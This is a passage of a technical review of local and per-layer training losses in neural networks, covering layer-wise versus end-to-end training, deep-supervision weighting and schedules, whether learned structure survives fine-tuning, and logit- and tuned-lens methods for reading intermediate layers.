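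Linear readouts fitted to each layer of ResNet50 showed where the difference arose. Their accuracy rose gradually with depth under end-to-end training, but with layer-wise training it jumped in the early layers and then stayed flat. The later layers therefore added almost nothing a linear readout could use.

Sakamoto and Sato then tested whether the later layers were failing to use information that the early layers had kept. They kept the layer-wise network up to the point where the plateau began and retrained everything above it end to end. Accuracy rose only from 89.9 to 90.8 per cent, while a network trained end to end throughout scored 94.8. They concluded that the early layers had already lost useful information. *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021) had proposed the same explanation in its information collapse hypothesis, which holds that local training makes blocks discard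 information that doesn't help reduce their own loss but would help the full network.

The retraining result has another possible explanation. Both networks eventually separated the training images perfectly. If the layers below the cut already did so, the retrained layers had almost no training error left to correct and would have improved little even if their input contained the information. Retraining them on images that were not used to train the lower layers would be a better test.

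### Layer-role differentiation

Because mutual information is so hard to estimate, Sakamoto and Sato used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead, which measures how strongly two things depend on each other by comparing similarities. One table records how similar each pair of images is in a layer's output, and another records how similar the pair is in the input, or whether they have the same label. HSIC is high when pairs that are similar in one table tend to be similar in the other. The estimate from m examples is

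HSIC = Tr(K H K′ H) / (m − 1)²

where K and K′ are the tables, H subtracts their averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix.

For example, a layer might process four pictures, two of cats and two of dogs, with each pair counted as 1 if similar and 0 if not. If the layer groups the cats together and the dogs together, its HSIC with the labels is 4/9. The HSIC is zero if the layer groups each cat with a dog or gives all four pictures the same output.

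The experiments used a normalized version with a smoother measure of similarity. The researchers estimated it from small batches, which biases the values, so they tracked each layer's value during training and avoided comparing values between layers.

In LeNet5, a small five-layer network, layer-wise and end-to-end training behaved alike on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the first layer's dependence on both the input and the labels rose and then fell under layer-wise training, but kept rising under end-to-end training. The final accuracy was 59.2 per cent with layer-wise training and 62.5 per cent with end-to-end training.

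In ResNet18's middle layers, dependence on the input and on the labels fell under both methods. In the last layers, end-to-end training slightly reduced dependence on the input but kept dependence on the labels high, as a good summary for classification should. Under layer-wise training, both fell there too. Sakamoto and Sato call the end-to-end pattern layer-role differentiation, because layers at different depths come to treat information differently. In layer-wise training, where every layer had the same loss and no information from later layers, all the layers learned to do much the same thing.

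They also suggest why it may help for middle layers to depend less on the labels. Earlier work had found that mixing the classes in the middle of a network improved its final classifications, and they prove that a low enough HSIC with the labels guarantees a certain amount of mixing. If this explanation is right, a loss that makes classes easy to separate at every depth could remove useful mixing.

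Layer-role differentiation is a weaker property than specialization. HSIC doesn't identify what any layer computes, and the researchers did not ablate layers to find out. Still, the result counts against the idea that layers will specialize if each is trained on its own loss.

### How a local loss can merge two inputs

To explain the falling HSIC, Sakamoto and Sato used an example with points on two circles. One class lies at distance 3 from the centre, mostly on the right, and the other at distance 1, mostly on the left. Distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly, but a linear readout cannot compute it.

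The first layer multiplies each point x by a 2 × 2 matrix W, and its readout takes a weighted sum vᵀWx, with v of length 1. If y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, the local loss averages

log(1 + exp(−2y vᵀWx))

over the points and adds λ‖W‖², a penalty on large weights. The horizontal coordinate helps the readout because the classes tend to lie on opposite sides. The vertical coordinate does not, since each class is spread equally above and below the centre. The loss therefore gives W no reason to keep the vertical coordinate, and the penalty shrinks the weights that carry it.

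| Factor applied to the vertical coordinate | Output for (0, 3) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| 0.32 | (0, 0.95) | (0, 0.32) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

At the end, the layer maps two points from different classes to the same point, so no later layer can separate them. It does the same to any two points where one lies directly above the other. This makes the classes as easy as possible for the layer's own readout to separate, but discards information that a better readout could have used.

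This collapse requires the penalty. Without it, the weights on the vertical coordinate could stay where they were, and the information would survive. Many networks are trained with such a penalty, but this example shows only that collapse can happen this way, not that this is what held back ResNet50.

It does make clear why a larger auxiliary network helps. A readout with a hidden layer could calculate distance from the centre, so the local loss would reward the first layer for keeping the vertical coordinate. In LeNet5, replacing the linear auxiliary network with a two-layer one removed the fall in the first layer's HSIC. Sakamoto and Sato give a general reason too. If q(y|z) is the probability the readout gives to the correct label y from the layer's output z, then

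I(Y; Z) ≥ E[log q(y|z)] + H(Y)

where I(Y; Z) is the information the output holds about the label, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and E is an average over examples. Minimizing cross-entropy raises the right-hand side. But the two sides are equal only if the readout makes the best possible use of z, so a weak readout gives the layer a poor guide to what is worth keeping.

Directly rewarding each layer for preserving information did not improve accuracy. In ResNet18, Sakamoto and Sato subtracted 0.05 times the HSIC between the input and each layer's output from that layer's local loss. The HSIC values rose throughout training, but accuracy was worse than with the original loss, and smaller weights didn't improve on it either. A layer can preserve everything by copying its input, without making anything more useful to the next layer. The extra term also affected every layer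 in the same way, so it didn't give them different roles.

### Why deep supervision need not lose the same information

Suppose the two-circle network has a second layer that computes the squared length of its input. When the vertical factor has shrunk to 0.32, the points (0, 3) and (0, 1) have squared lengths of about 0.9 and 0.1. For a factor s, the gap between them is 8s². The second layer's loss falls as this gap widens, so its gradient pushes s upwards. Under deep supervision, this gradient reaches the first layer and works against the penalty, but under local learning it stops at the boundary between the layers.

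A strong penalty could drive s to zero despite this protection. Once s is exactly zero, the gradient of 8s² is also zero, so a later loss can prevent a collapse more easily than it can undo one.

Wu and colleagues describe the same effect in general terms. If an early layer gives nearly the same output for two inputs that need different answers, the errors at the final layer differ. Gradients carry this difference back, so the early layer's update depends on the distinction it was losing. With a local loss, the early layer does not receive the final layer's errors.

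They trained a 12-layer image network with the goodness loss and varied how many layers the gradients could cross. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.0 per cent with one-layer blocks, 67.6 with three-layer blocks and 78.7 when gradients crossed all twelve layers. Standard end-to-end training reached 85.7. So about 26 of the 33 points between one-layer blocks and standard training came from letting gradients travel further, and the rest probably came from the choice of loss. This is the best evidence that blocked gradients cause much of the harm, because the network and the kind of loss stayed the same as the block size changed.

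Sakamoto and Sato's results therefore shouldn't be applied directly to deep supervision, where gradients from the final loss still reach every layer. Deep supervision can still harm a network, as it did when Huang and colleagues added an early classifier to a ResNet. But because later losses also train the early layers, whether an early layer loses information depends on the balance between its own loss and the later ones.

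### Local losses that build features over depth

Layer-wise training can keep improving accuracy beyond the first few layers. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) trained an eight-layer image network one layer at a time, freezing each layer before adding the next. With linear auxiliary networks, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses for about 23 per cent of images at the first layer and about 80 per cent at the last. The rise was nearly steady over the first five layers.

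The task may explain much of the difference from Sakamoto and Sato's plateau. One layer with a small readout can't classify ImageNet's thousand classes well, so later layers can still improve the result considerably. On CIFAR-10, the early part of a ResNet50 may be able to fit nearly all the training images. Belilovsky and colleagues also shrank the images with an operation that discards no information.

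Larger auxiliary networks helped here too. Giving each one two hidden layers raised top-one accuracy from 58.1 to 69.7 per cent. On VGG-11, a standard network, layer-wise training reached 67.6 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent for end-to-end training. In smaller experiments on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of linear readouts rose more slowly in the early layers with larger auxiliary networks but ended higher. Training each layer for immediate linear decodability is therefore not the best way to achieve linear decodability at the final layer.

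In *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024) took this further by building each auxiliary network from the same types of layer that come later in the main network. A ResNet-101 with 34 separately trained blocks scored 76.7 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 77.3 for end-to-end training. On CIFAR-10, linear readouts from their networks were less accurate than those from other local methods in early layers and more accurate in later ones, closely following the end-to-end pattern. The auxiliary network gives each block a rough stand-in for the layers above it, and the gradient through that stand-in partly substitutes for the gradient from a later loss.

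The choice of loss also matters. *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals* combined cross-entropy with similarity matching and reached a test error of 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, better than any layer-wise result in Sakamoto and Sato's table. Neither loss alone equalled end-to-end training in its experiments. But the result seems to depend heavily on the network. The paper found that VGG-like networks worked best, and when Ma and colleagues tried the combined loss on a ResNet-110 with 55 separate blocks, accuracy was only 75.0 per cent.

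Other methods try to stop blocks discarding information. *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* trains each block to retain information about the input while gradually dropping what is irrelevant to the task. When Ma and colleagues tested this method on the same 55-block network, it reached 87.0 per cent, against 94.6 for end-to-end training and 94.0 for Ma and colleagues' own method. It beat most of the other local methods, but keeping information was again not enough to match end-to-end training. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to already trained language models. It stops the gradient halfway up the network, so the upper half learns the new task while the lower half learns to reconstruct features.

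Greedy InfoMax (2019) trains each layer without labels. *LocalProp* (Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu, 2026) describes each layer as learning to preserve the most salient structure in the previous layer's output. *HPFF* (2024) argues that self-supervised losses of this kind make features less likely to disappear between blocks. These losses don't push early layers to classify, so there is good reason to expect features to build up more gradually. However, Ma and colleagues point out that most of these methods have used only a few blocks.

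The contrastive loss behind Greedy InfoMax also failed in a language model. When Moon and colleagues combined it with ordinary next-token prediction in a two-block model, the gap to end-to-end training grew from 0.028 to 0.154 nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy computed with natural logarithms). The first block could satisfy the extra loss by keeping track of each token's position and source document, so it preserved that information instead of the information later layers needed.

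Forward-Forward scales each layer's outputs so that the next layer cannot reuse its goodness. This forces layers to find new features, which might give them different roles. When Sakamoto and Sato tested the original method on CIFAR-10, it scored 9.4 per cent, no better than guessing, because convolutions easily erased the label. Representing labels as images and mixing them in just before the layer being trained raised accuracy to 48.7 per cent. But adding layers still lowered accuracy, so the new features did not help.

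Recent versions train deeper networks. According to *HCL-FF*, DeeperForward trained a 17-layer network by using the mean of the outputs as the goodness, though its features still lose meaning once the goodness is removed. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives each block a learned readout and a cross-entropy loss, making it much closer to ordinary local learning. That may be the more promising direction. In Wu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, methods based on goodness scored 31 to 42 per cent with ResNets of various depths, while methods with richer local supervision came within about 5 to 8 points of end-to-end training.

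### The best results of 2025 and 2026

*MAN++* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on par with end-to-end training in image models. Each auxiliary network incorporates a running average of the next block's weights, so a block learns something about how the next one will process its output, even though no gradient crosses the boundary. Without such help, strictly local training still lowers accuracy. Grigore and colleagues trained a small vision transformer one block at a time and reached 37.1 per cent on ImageNet, against 76.9 for end-to-end training. The blockwise-trained model's linear readouts showed the familiar early rise and plateau. On CIFAR-10, letting gradients cross four blocks at a time brought accuracy to 86.2 per cent, one percentage point below end-to-end training.

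Results for language models appear to conflict on whether the gap between local and end-to-end training grows with model size. Wu and colleagues, using a local cross-entropy loss, found that it widened. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 20 per cent higher than under end-to-end training in a two-layer model and 51 per cent higher in a 12-layer one. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, trained models of 340 million to 2 billion parameters and found that the gap narrowed. With four blocks, it fell from 11.2 per cent for the smallest model to 6.1 per cent for the largest. With two blocks, the gap for the largest model was 3.1 per cent.

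The number of boundaries where gradients stop probably explains most of this. Wu and colleagues' larger models had more layers and therefore more boundaries. Yin and colleagues' models all had 24 layers, with at least six layers learning together in each block. Moon and colleagues found that the gap more than doubled when they went from two blocks to four. But Yin and colleagues trained every model on the same 15 billion tokens, so the largest had far fewer tokens per parameter, which may explain some of the narrowing.

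SOLO mainly changed the readouts. Ordinary local learning gives each auxiliary network its own output map from features to words. In SOLO, they all use a copy of the model's output map, which only the final loss updates. The copy gives earlier blocks information about what the last block has learned, without passing gradients back to them. This lowered perplexity without adding overhead. Rotating the shared map differently for each block of a small model raised perplexity by up to 13.3 points, although each auxiliary network could still produce the same predictions. Blocks seem to work together better when they represent words in the same directions.

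The shared readout also makes the model easier to read. Intermediate predictions from a 1.3-billion-parameter SOLO model agreed with its final prediction 71 to 75 per cent of the time. For an end-to-end model, read through its final readout, agreement was 16 to 51 per cent. Some of this difference comes from the auxiliary networks, which process SOLO's intermediate outputs before they reach the readout.

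Layers can become more readable without dividing up the work better. Moon and colleagues trained models of 125 and 400 million parameters and compared the local losses of their four blocks. With ordinary next-token prediction, the four loss curves almost coincided, so the later blocks barely improved on the first. They call this representation myopia, but note that it doesn't prove the first block discarded anything. A larger auxiliary network lowered all four curves without separating them.

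Giving the first block an extra target did help. When its auxiliary network also had to predict the token after next, the gap in the 400-million-parameter model fell from 0.075 to 0.062 nats. Giving all the auxiliary networks the same extra target raised the gap to 0.086. Each configuration was trained only once, but both differences were several times the 0.0025 nats that Moon and colleagues measured between repeated runs. The extra target may lead an early block to keep information that later layers can use, while a block near the output may have too few layers above it to benefit.

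## Choosing the layers, weights, schedule and target

Moon and colleagues' extra target helped when applied only to the first block but hurt when applied to every block. The effect of a per-layer loss therefore depends on which layers have it, as well as on its target, its weight and how long it is applied. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from engineers who want models that need less compute or run faster, and they report accuracy much more often than internal structure.

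### Which depths get a loss

A model with losses at only a few depths can be unusable at every other depth. *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) nests three language models of 500 million, 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The smallest is a stack of 24 layers. The next adds ten wider layers on top, and the largest adds five that are wider still. Each model has its own readout. Training uses deep supervision, with the two intermediate losses weighted the same as the final one. On average across seven benchmarks, each model scored within half a point of a separately trained one, and training the suite took 36 per cent less computation.

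Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Telescopic Language Models*, rebuilt a 200-million-parameter version of this design with 20 layers and measured its perplexity after every layer. They then trained the same architecture on the same 20 billion tokens with a different loss. At each step, their method picks a random depth k and adds the loss of the model cut off at that depth to the loss of the full model:

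L_step = ℓ(F_k) + ℓ(F_20)

F_k is the prediction after k layers and ℓ is cross-entropy. The second term, called the anchor, trains the full model at every step. The table gives perplexities when all twenty depths are equally likely.

| Layers run | Random depth plus full model | Losses at layers 11, 16 and 20 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 438,883 |
| 11 | 26.5 | 21.9 |
| 13 | 22.6 | 285 |
| 16 | 21.8 | 17.5 |
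| 20 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

After one layer, the three-exit model has a perplexity above 49,152, which is what guessing uniformly among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary would give. This is possible only because the model assigns high probability to wrong tokens. Layers 12 to 15 do compute something useful, since the exit at layer 16 depends on them. But the readout for that part of the network was trained only on layer 16's output, and this mismatch causes some of the collapse. Even so, people who want to inspect a model at layer 13 can't rely on losses at layers 11 and 16 to make it readable there.

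The random-depth method failed in the same way at every depth it left out. One version favoured shallow depths but never picked the first layer, and its perplexity was 40 after two layers but 6,740 after one.

A separately trained model of the full size reached a perplexity of 13.98, against 14.99 for the random-depth model, a gap of about 7 per cent. The extra losses may not account for all of this gap, because the nested design makes the first eleven layers only a third as wide as the last four. The three-exit model was also no better at full size, so supervising seventeen more depths did no measurable harm there, although it did make the exits at layers 11 and 16 worse. Zhang and colleagues ran most of these comparisons with a single random seed, and the results may not hold for models a hundred times larger.

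Some losses help little in the middle of a network. In *SimReg*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a contrastive loss that groups the vectors from which a model should predict the same token. In a 1-billion-parameter model, adding it at the last layer lowered the training loss, but adding it at intermediate layers had a negligible effect. They suggest that the middle layers hold a mix of contextual information that does not yet correspond to any particular next word.

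### How much each loss counts

Averaged over many steps, the random-depth loss is

L = ℓ(F_20) + (1/20) Σ ℓ(F_k),  with k running from 1 to 20

This is ordinary deep supervision with a small loss at every layer. Picking one depth at a time reduces the compute per step but makes the gradients noisier. The nineteen intermediate losses have a combined weight of 0.95, and the final loss has a weight of 1.05. Layer 1 receives gradients from all the intermediate losses, but layer 11 receives them only from intermediate losses with a combined weight of 0.45. Kerce used a much lower combined intermediate weight of 0.25, with a final weight of 1.

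Changing the probabilities of the depths changes these weights, so Zhang and colleagues' experiments also test how much the balance matters.

| Training | Combined weight of intermediate losses | Weight of final loss | Perplexity of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed exits, equal weights | about 2 | 1 | 14.98 |
| Random depth, all equally likely | 0.95 | 1.05 | 14.99 |
| Random depth, shallow ones favoured | 0.98 | 1.02 | 14.99 |
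| Random depth, only the three exits | 0.67 | 1.33 | 14.65 |
| Shallow ones favoured, no anchor | 0.98 | 0.02 | 22.32 |

The final loss does not have to outweigh the others, but it can't be negligible. Without the full-depth anchor, only about 1.7 per cent of steps trained the full model, and its perplexity rose from 14.99 to 22.32, although average quality across all depths barely changed. A further control showed that the damage came from the missing full-depth gradient, not from the reduced computation per step.

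The first and fourth rows have losses at the same three depths, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the weights. Each smaller exit counts as much as the final loss in the first row and a quarter as much in the fourth. The lower weight improved the full model's perplexity from 14.98 to 14.65 (14.67 with a second seed) but worsened perplexity at layer 11 from 21.9 to 24.4. The 21.9 comes from a version whose smaller exits also learned from the full model's predictions, which may explain part of the difference. Godey and Artzi likewise found that rebalancing their equal weights closed much of the remaining gap to separately trained models and changed which of the three sizes lagged furthest behind.

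Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, used weights that rise much more steeply with depth. They attached a loss to every layer of existing Llama models and read all of them through the model's own final readout. Counting the N layers from zero, layer l has the weight

e · l(l + 1)/2

and the last layer has N − 1 + e · (N − 1)(N − 2)/2, where e is a number between 0 and 1. They then divide every weight by the total. In a 32-layer model with e = 0.2, the sixteenth layer's loss makes up about 2 per cent of the total, the thirty-first layer's 8 per cent, and the final loss only 11 per cent. Steeply rising weights can therefore still leave the final loss in a small minority when there are many layers. When Elhoushi and colleagues applied all the losses at every step, training slowed down and the last layer became less accurate.

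### When to add the losses and when to stop

Their remedy was to apply only some of the losses at a time. In one schedule, the layers take turns, and each layer's loss is active once every R steps. With R set to 8, as in their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, about four layers have a loss at each step. Another schedule starts with the deepest layer's loss and adds the losses of shallower layers one by one until halfway through training.

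LayerSkip also skips layers at random during training, a method known as layer dropout. Layer l is skipped with probability

p_l = p_max (2^(l/(N−1)) − 1)

In a 32-layer model with p_max at 0.1, training never skips the first layer, skips the seventeenth about 4 per cent of the time and skips the final layer 10 per cent of the time. The model therefore learns to depend less on its later layers.

Elhoushi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 model on another 52 billion tokens in this way. After this training, its perplexity on Wikipedia when cut off after layer 16 was 8.1, down from 1,900, and the full model's stayed at 4.3. But the full model did worse on some harder tests, falling from 46.0 to 43.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Llama 3 8B lost more, falling from 66.5 to 60.5 per cent on MMLU and from 54.2 to 45.0 per cent on grade-school mathematics problems. So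 a stable perplexity doesn't guarantee that the full model has kept its abilities. The original models did not have the extra training, however, so the new data may have caused some of the decline.

Layer dropout is a questionable addition for someone who wants separable parts. It rewards a network for working when a layer is missing, which is close to rewarding redundancy. The per-layer losses don't require it. Elhoushi and colleagues also tested each ingredient alone, but they compared accuracy and did not measure how computation was divided among the layers.

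In 2018, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues used nearly the opposite schedule in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*. Their transformer had 64 layers and predicted text one character at a time. Every layer started with a loss. The loss at intermediate layer l ended after a fraction l/128 of the planned training, so the shallowest losses stopped first and only the final layer's loss remained after the halfway point. Leaving out the intermediate losses raised the model's cross-entropy from 1.062 to 1.158 bits per character.

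Al-Rfou and colleagues struggled to train networks of more than ten layers without extra losses. Llama models with 32 layers train well with a single loss, so modern designs may gain much less from extra ones. Losses used only to get a deep network started can end early, but LayerSkip needs exits that still work when training finishes. When Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch without exit losses, its middle layer became harder to decode with the final readout as training went on. An exit whose loss ends too early could drift in the same way.

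Ending a loss early can also help when its target is only a rough guide. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024) introduced REPA, a method for training diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise. REPA adds a loss that makes the features of a middle layer resemble those of a vision encoder, a network already trained to recognize what is in a picture. A small readout maps the layer's features to the encoder's, and the loss falls as their cosine similarity rises.

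REPA speeds up early training considerably, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, found that the benefit fades and can reverse. They compared the gradients of the alignment loss and the denoising loss in the network's eighth block, for images with little noise left. The cosine between the gradients was positive for the first 200,000 steps, fell towards zero over the next 200,000 and then turned negative. They attribute this to the encoder ignoring fine detail that the generator must eventually produce. This explanation is supported by their finding that giving the encoder blurred images left the early benefit almost unchanged. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) offers the same explanation and finds the conflict more pronounced in generators that work directly on pixels.

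Wang, Zhao and colleagues also aligned the generator's attention patterns with the encoder's, then switched off both losses after 250,000 steps. At 500,000 steps, the model's FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, was 5.3, compared with 8.1 for a model that kept the losses throughout. But at 400,000 steps, the model that had dropped the losses was worse, with an FID of 7.3 compared with 5.5. Two smaller models also did better when the losses were dropped early, so dropping them early probably helps, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

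The choice of layers also mattered. In one of the smaller models, aligning the attention patterns of four middle blocks gave an FID of 7.9. Aligning only two of them gave 8.9, and adding two shallower blocks gave 8.3. The paper argues that the first blocks handle noisy input and that the last ones should be left unconstrained so they can produce the image.

### Whether the structure outlasts the loss

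Al-Rfou and colleagues got their best model about half a million steps after the last intermediate loss had ended, so the benefit to the output lasted. They did not report whether the middle layers could still predict text. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) tested more directly whether an internal procedure persists after its supervision stops.

Shapiro looped the middle twelve layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, and supplied the output of the first six layers again on each new loop. Each question listed, in scrambled order, who passes to whom, and the model had to name the person a given number of passes after a starting person. If Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, then for a question starting from Ben, the loss trained the model to predict Max after the first loop, Eve after the second and Kai after the third, using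 the same readout each time. After thousands of steps of this training, Shapiro ran 1,000 more with a loss on the final answer only.

The model still followed the stepwise procedure. On new questions, 625 of 640 intermediate states held the right name. When Shapiro ran the model for more loops than the questions required, 357 of the 384 extra states held the next name in the chain, and only one still held the answer. A version that kept the original weights frozen and trained about 6 million added parameters did slightly better, with 636 of 640 and 380 of 384. The model had evidently learned to apply the rule once per loop. A version trained with stepwise supervision for up to 12 passes was still right 70 per cent of the time at 18 passes.

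This result may not generalize far. A thousand training steps is a short test, and a model that already answers correctly gets only a weak gradient from the final loss. That loss may also have kept rewarding the stepwise procedure. If the last phase mixed questions of different lengths, the loss would apply to the first loop's output on one-pass questions, the second loop's on two-pass questions, and so on. Because every loop uses the same weights, the model also could not easily reorganize one step without affecting the others, whereas an ordinary stack of separate layers could.

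This and the different intermediate predictions in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* suggest that a final loss may not lead a network to a stepwise solution but can leave an existing one in place.

Training on a different task did far more damage. Shapiro trained the frozen-weights version to follow the rule backwards, with between a quarter and a third of the examples still drawn from the original task. Within 100 steps, accuracy on the worst-performing group of original questions had fallen to 9 per cent. Training on the same forward rule written as ordinary sentences did much less harm. With half the examples drawn from the original task, accuracy stayed above 94 per cent at every question length. This matters for safety because developers routinely fine-tune models after pretraining, and a structure that survives the removal of its own loss may not survive fine-tuning. Any claim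 about the structure therefore needs testing again on the finished model.

### The same answer at every depth, or a different one

Shapiro's loops each had their own target. Most per-layer losses for language models instead train every layer to predict the same next token. A small calculation shows why this difference matters.

Suppose a network must find the third name after Ben, and the list links sixteen names at random. With identical targets, layers 1, 2 and 3 are all trained to answer Kai. With different targets, they are trained to answer Max, Eve and Kai. Let Y_1 and Y_2 be the targets of the first two layers. The uncertainty that remains about the second target once the first is known is

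H(Y_2 | Y_1) = 0 if the targets are identical

H(Y_2 | Y_1) = log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits if the next name could equally be any of the other fifteen

In the first case, once layer 1 has met its target, layer 2 can meet its own by copying. If layer 1 can't find Kai, the loss still rewards it for any clue that makes Kai more likely, and rewards layer 2 for improving on the same guess. The loss doesn't directly reward layer 1 for finding Max, which is the step the later layers need. In the second case, copying Max gives the wrong answer at layer 2, so some part of the network has to look up who follows Max.

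When every layer has the same target, later layers can still improve on earlier ones, as in the random-depth model, where perplexity fell from 81 to 15 over twenty layers. But they are all improving the same prediction, and later layers may have little left to add once an early one predicts well, as in Moon and colleagues' four blocks.

HuBERT, a speech model, learns to predict labels for hidden stretches of audio, using a single loss at the top of its twelve layers. In the trained model, the layers from the fifth upwards carry most of the information about phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, while tasks that depend on the speaker's voice draw more on the lower layers. In *Self-Supervised Learning for speech recognition with Intermediate layer supervision*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted more of the network to learn the content of speech, so they added the same prediction task at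 layer 4.

The researchers grouped each layer's outputs into clusters and measured the share of uncertainty about the phoneme that knowing the cluster removed. This share exceeded 0.6 in layers 5 to 12 of HuBERT. With the extra loss, it exceeded 0.6 in layers 2 to 12, and the layers had similar scores. After training on 100 hours of transcribed speech, the new model made 23.5 per cent fewer word errors than HuBERT on the harder test recordings, but it was worse at tasks that involve recognizing speakers. Using the identical target had made the lower layers do more of the upper layers' work and less of their own. The researchers also changed how the model represents position, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

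Another speech model of the same period, w2v-BERT, gives its layers different tasks. A middle layer has to tell the correct sound representation from wrong ones, and the top layer predicts labels for the masked audio. This looks better suited to dividing the work between layers, but its designers chose it to simplify training. Testing this properly would mean training the same network with each scheme and then looking for speaker and phoneme information in every layer.

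Distillation, which trains one model to match the probabilities that another predicts, makes intermediate targets even more alike. In Godey and Artzi's suite, the largest model's predictions supply 30 per cent of each smaller model's loss, and the actual next token supplies the rest. In their 200-million-parameter version, distillation lowered the smallest model's perplexity from 26.62 to 26.16 but raised the largest's from 15.46 to 15.62. In the full suite, the two larger models chose the same next token more often than separately trained models of those sizes, partly because they share weights. Agreement between depths is useful when a small model drafts text for a large one to check, but not for dividing up a computation. The suite produced text 14 to 26 per cent faster with such drafting.

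*NITP* (2026) improved a 3-billion-parameter language model by training it to predict how one of its own shallow layers would represent the next token. Aligning it with the shallow layer's representation of the current token instead made both the loss and the benchmark scores much worse. These results fit the distinction between old and new information well, because the network has already computed the current token's representation at that position but has to predict the next token's.

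Different targets let the layers divide the work but don't force them to, because the losses still don't determine where the network first computes each answer. If layer 1 were powerful enough, it could find Max, Eve and Kai at once and write them into separate parts of the residual stream. Each layer's readout could then pick out its own name, and all three losses would be low even if layers 2 and 3 did nothing.

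Shapiro's design makes this harder because all the loops share one readout, so each name has to replace the last in the part of the stream it reads. The network could still store the later names elsewhere in the stream. Targets that each need one more step than a single layer can perform would make such shortcuts harder, but engineers rarely know in advance how much a layer can do.

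## Measuring what can be read from each layer

To find out which layers an answer can be read from, researchers attach a readout to each layer and measure the readout's accuracy. That accuracy depends on the readout as well as the layer, which matters especially for per-layer losses because they train both.

### Three ways to read a layer

Researchers freeze the model, run it on many inputs and save each layer's output h_l. They then turn h_l into a prediction by one of three methods.

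| Method | Prediction from layer l | Parts to fit | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(U · norm(h_l)) | none | none |
| Tuned lens | softmax(U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)) | A_l and b_l | the model's own final prediction |
| Linear probe | softmax(W_l h_l + c_l) | W_l and c_l | labels for a named property |

The model's final readout consists of norm, which rescales the vector, and U, which gives each word a score. Softmax turns scores into probabilities.

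The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final readout, unchanged, to an intermediate layer. It gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. It usually errs by missing information that is present in a different form. Suppose a model has to choose between "cat" and "dog", and the two numbers in its stream are the words' scores. A middle layer outputs (3, 1) when the next word is "cat" and (3, 2) when it is "dog", and the later layers always add (−1.5, 0). The final scores are (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 2), so the model is always right. At the middle layer, the logit lens predicts "cat" both times, although that layer already separates the two cases.

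*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of bias by comparing the lens's average prediction over many texts with the model's average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of two other models, the lens's top prediction was often the last word of the input.

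The lens can also rank cases correctly but put the cutoff between classes in the wrong place, as in the cat and dog example. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found this in models that make predictions from tables of data. From the middle layers onwards, the final readout ranked cases as well as readouts fitted to each layer did, but its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was much lower.

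When a layer scores poorly on the logit lens, the right control is to fit a map from its output to the last layer's and check whether the score improves. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) fitted such maps by ordinary linear regression. In a 48-layer GPT-2, the mapped outputs matched the model's final predicted word more often than the unmapped ones, by over 20 percentage points at every layer up to the 44th.

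The tuned lens fits such a map by minimizing the difference (the KL divergence) between its predictions and the model's final ones. In the cat and dog example, b_l = (−1.5, 0) fixes the error. Belrose and colleagues chose the model's own predictions as the target so that training would not push the lens to extract information beyond what the model has learned. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two lenses on a 12-layer language model. At the sixth layer, the logit lens predicted the next token correctly 8.6 per cent of the time and the tuned lens 16.2 per cent. At the last layer, both scored 39.0 per cent.

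A tuned lens can look informative even when the layer contributes nothing, because its bias b_l can learn to predict common words on its own. A lens fitted with only b_l gives a baseline for comparison. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that at early layers the tuned lens mostly predicts common words, whereas the logit lens mostly predicts rare ones. The paper tested whether the common-word predictions came from training the lens and concluded that they reflect what the layers contain.

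Another error is to use a tuned lens on inputs unlike those used to fit it. *SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fitted one on multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy was 70.6 per cent on those questions but only 52.6 per cent on yes/no questions, where a method that ran two tokens through the model's remaining layers reached 84.9 per cent. *LatentLens* (2026) fitted tuned lenses to the positions where four models process parts of an image. The tuned lenses beat the logit lens in only one model, by 1.8 points. The final prediction at such positions may be a poor target for fitting a lens, since models usually aren't trained to predict anything there.

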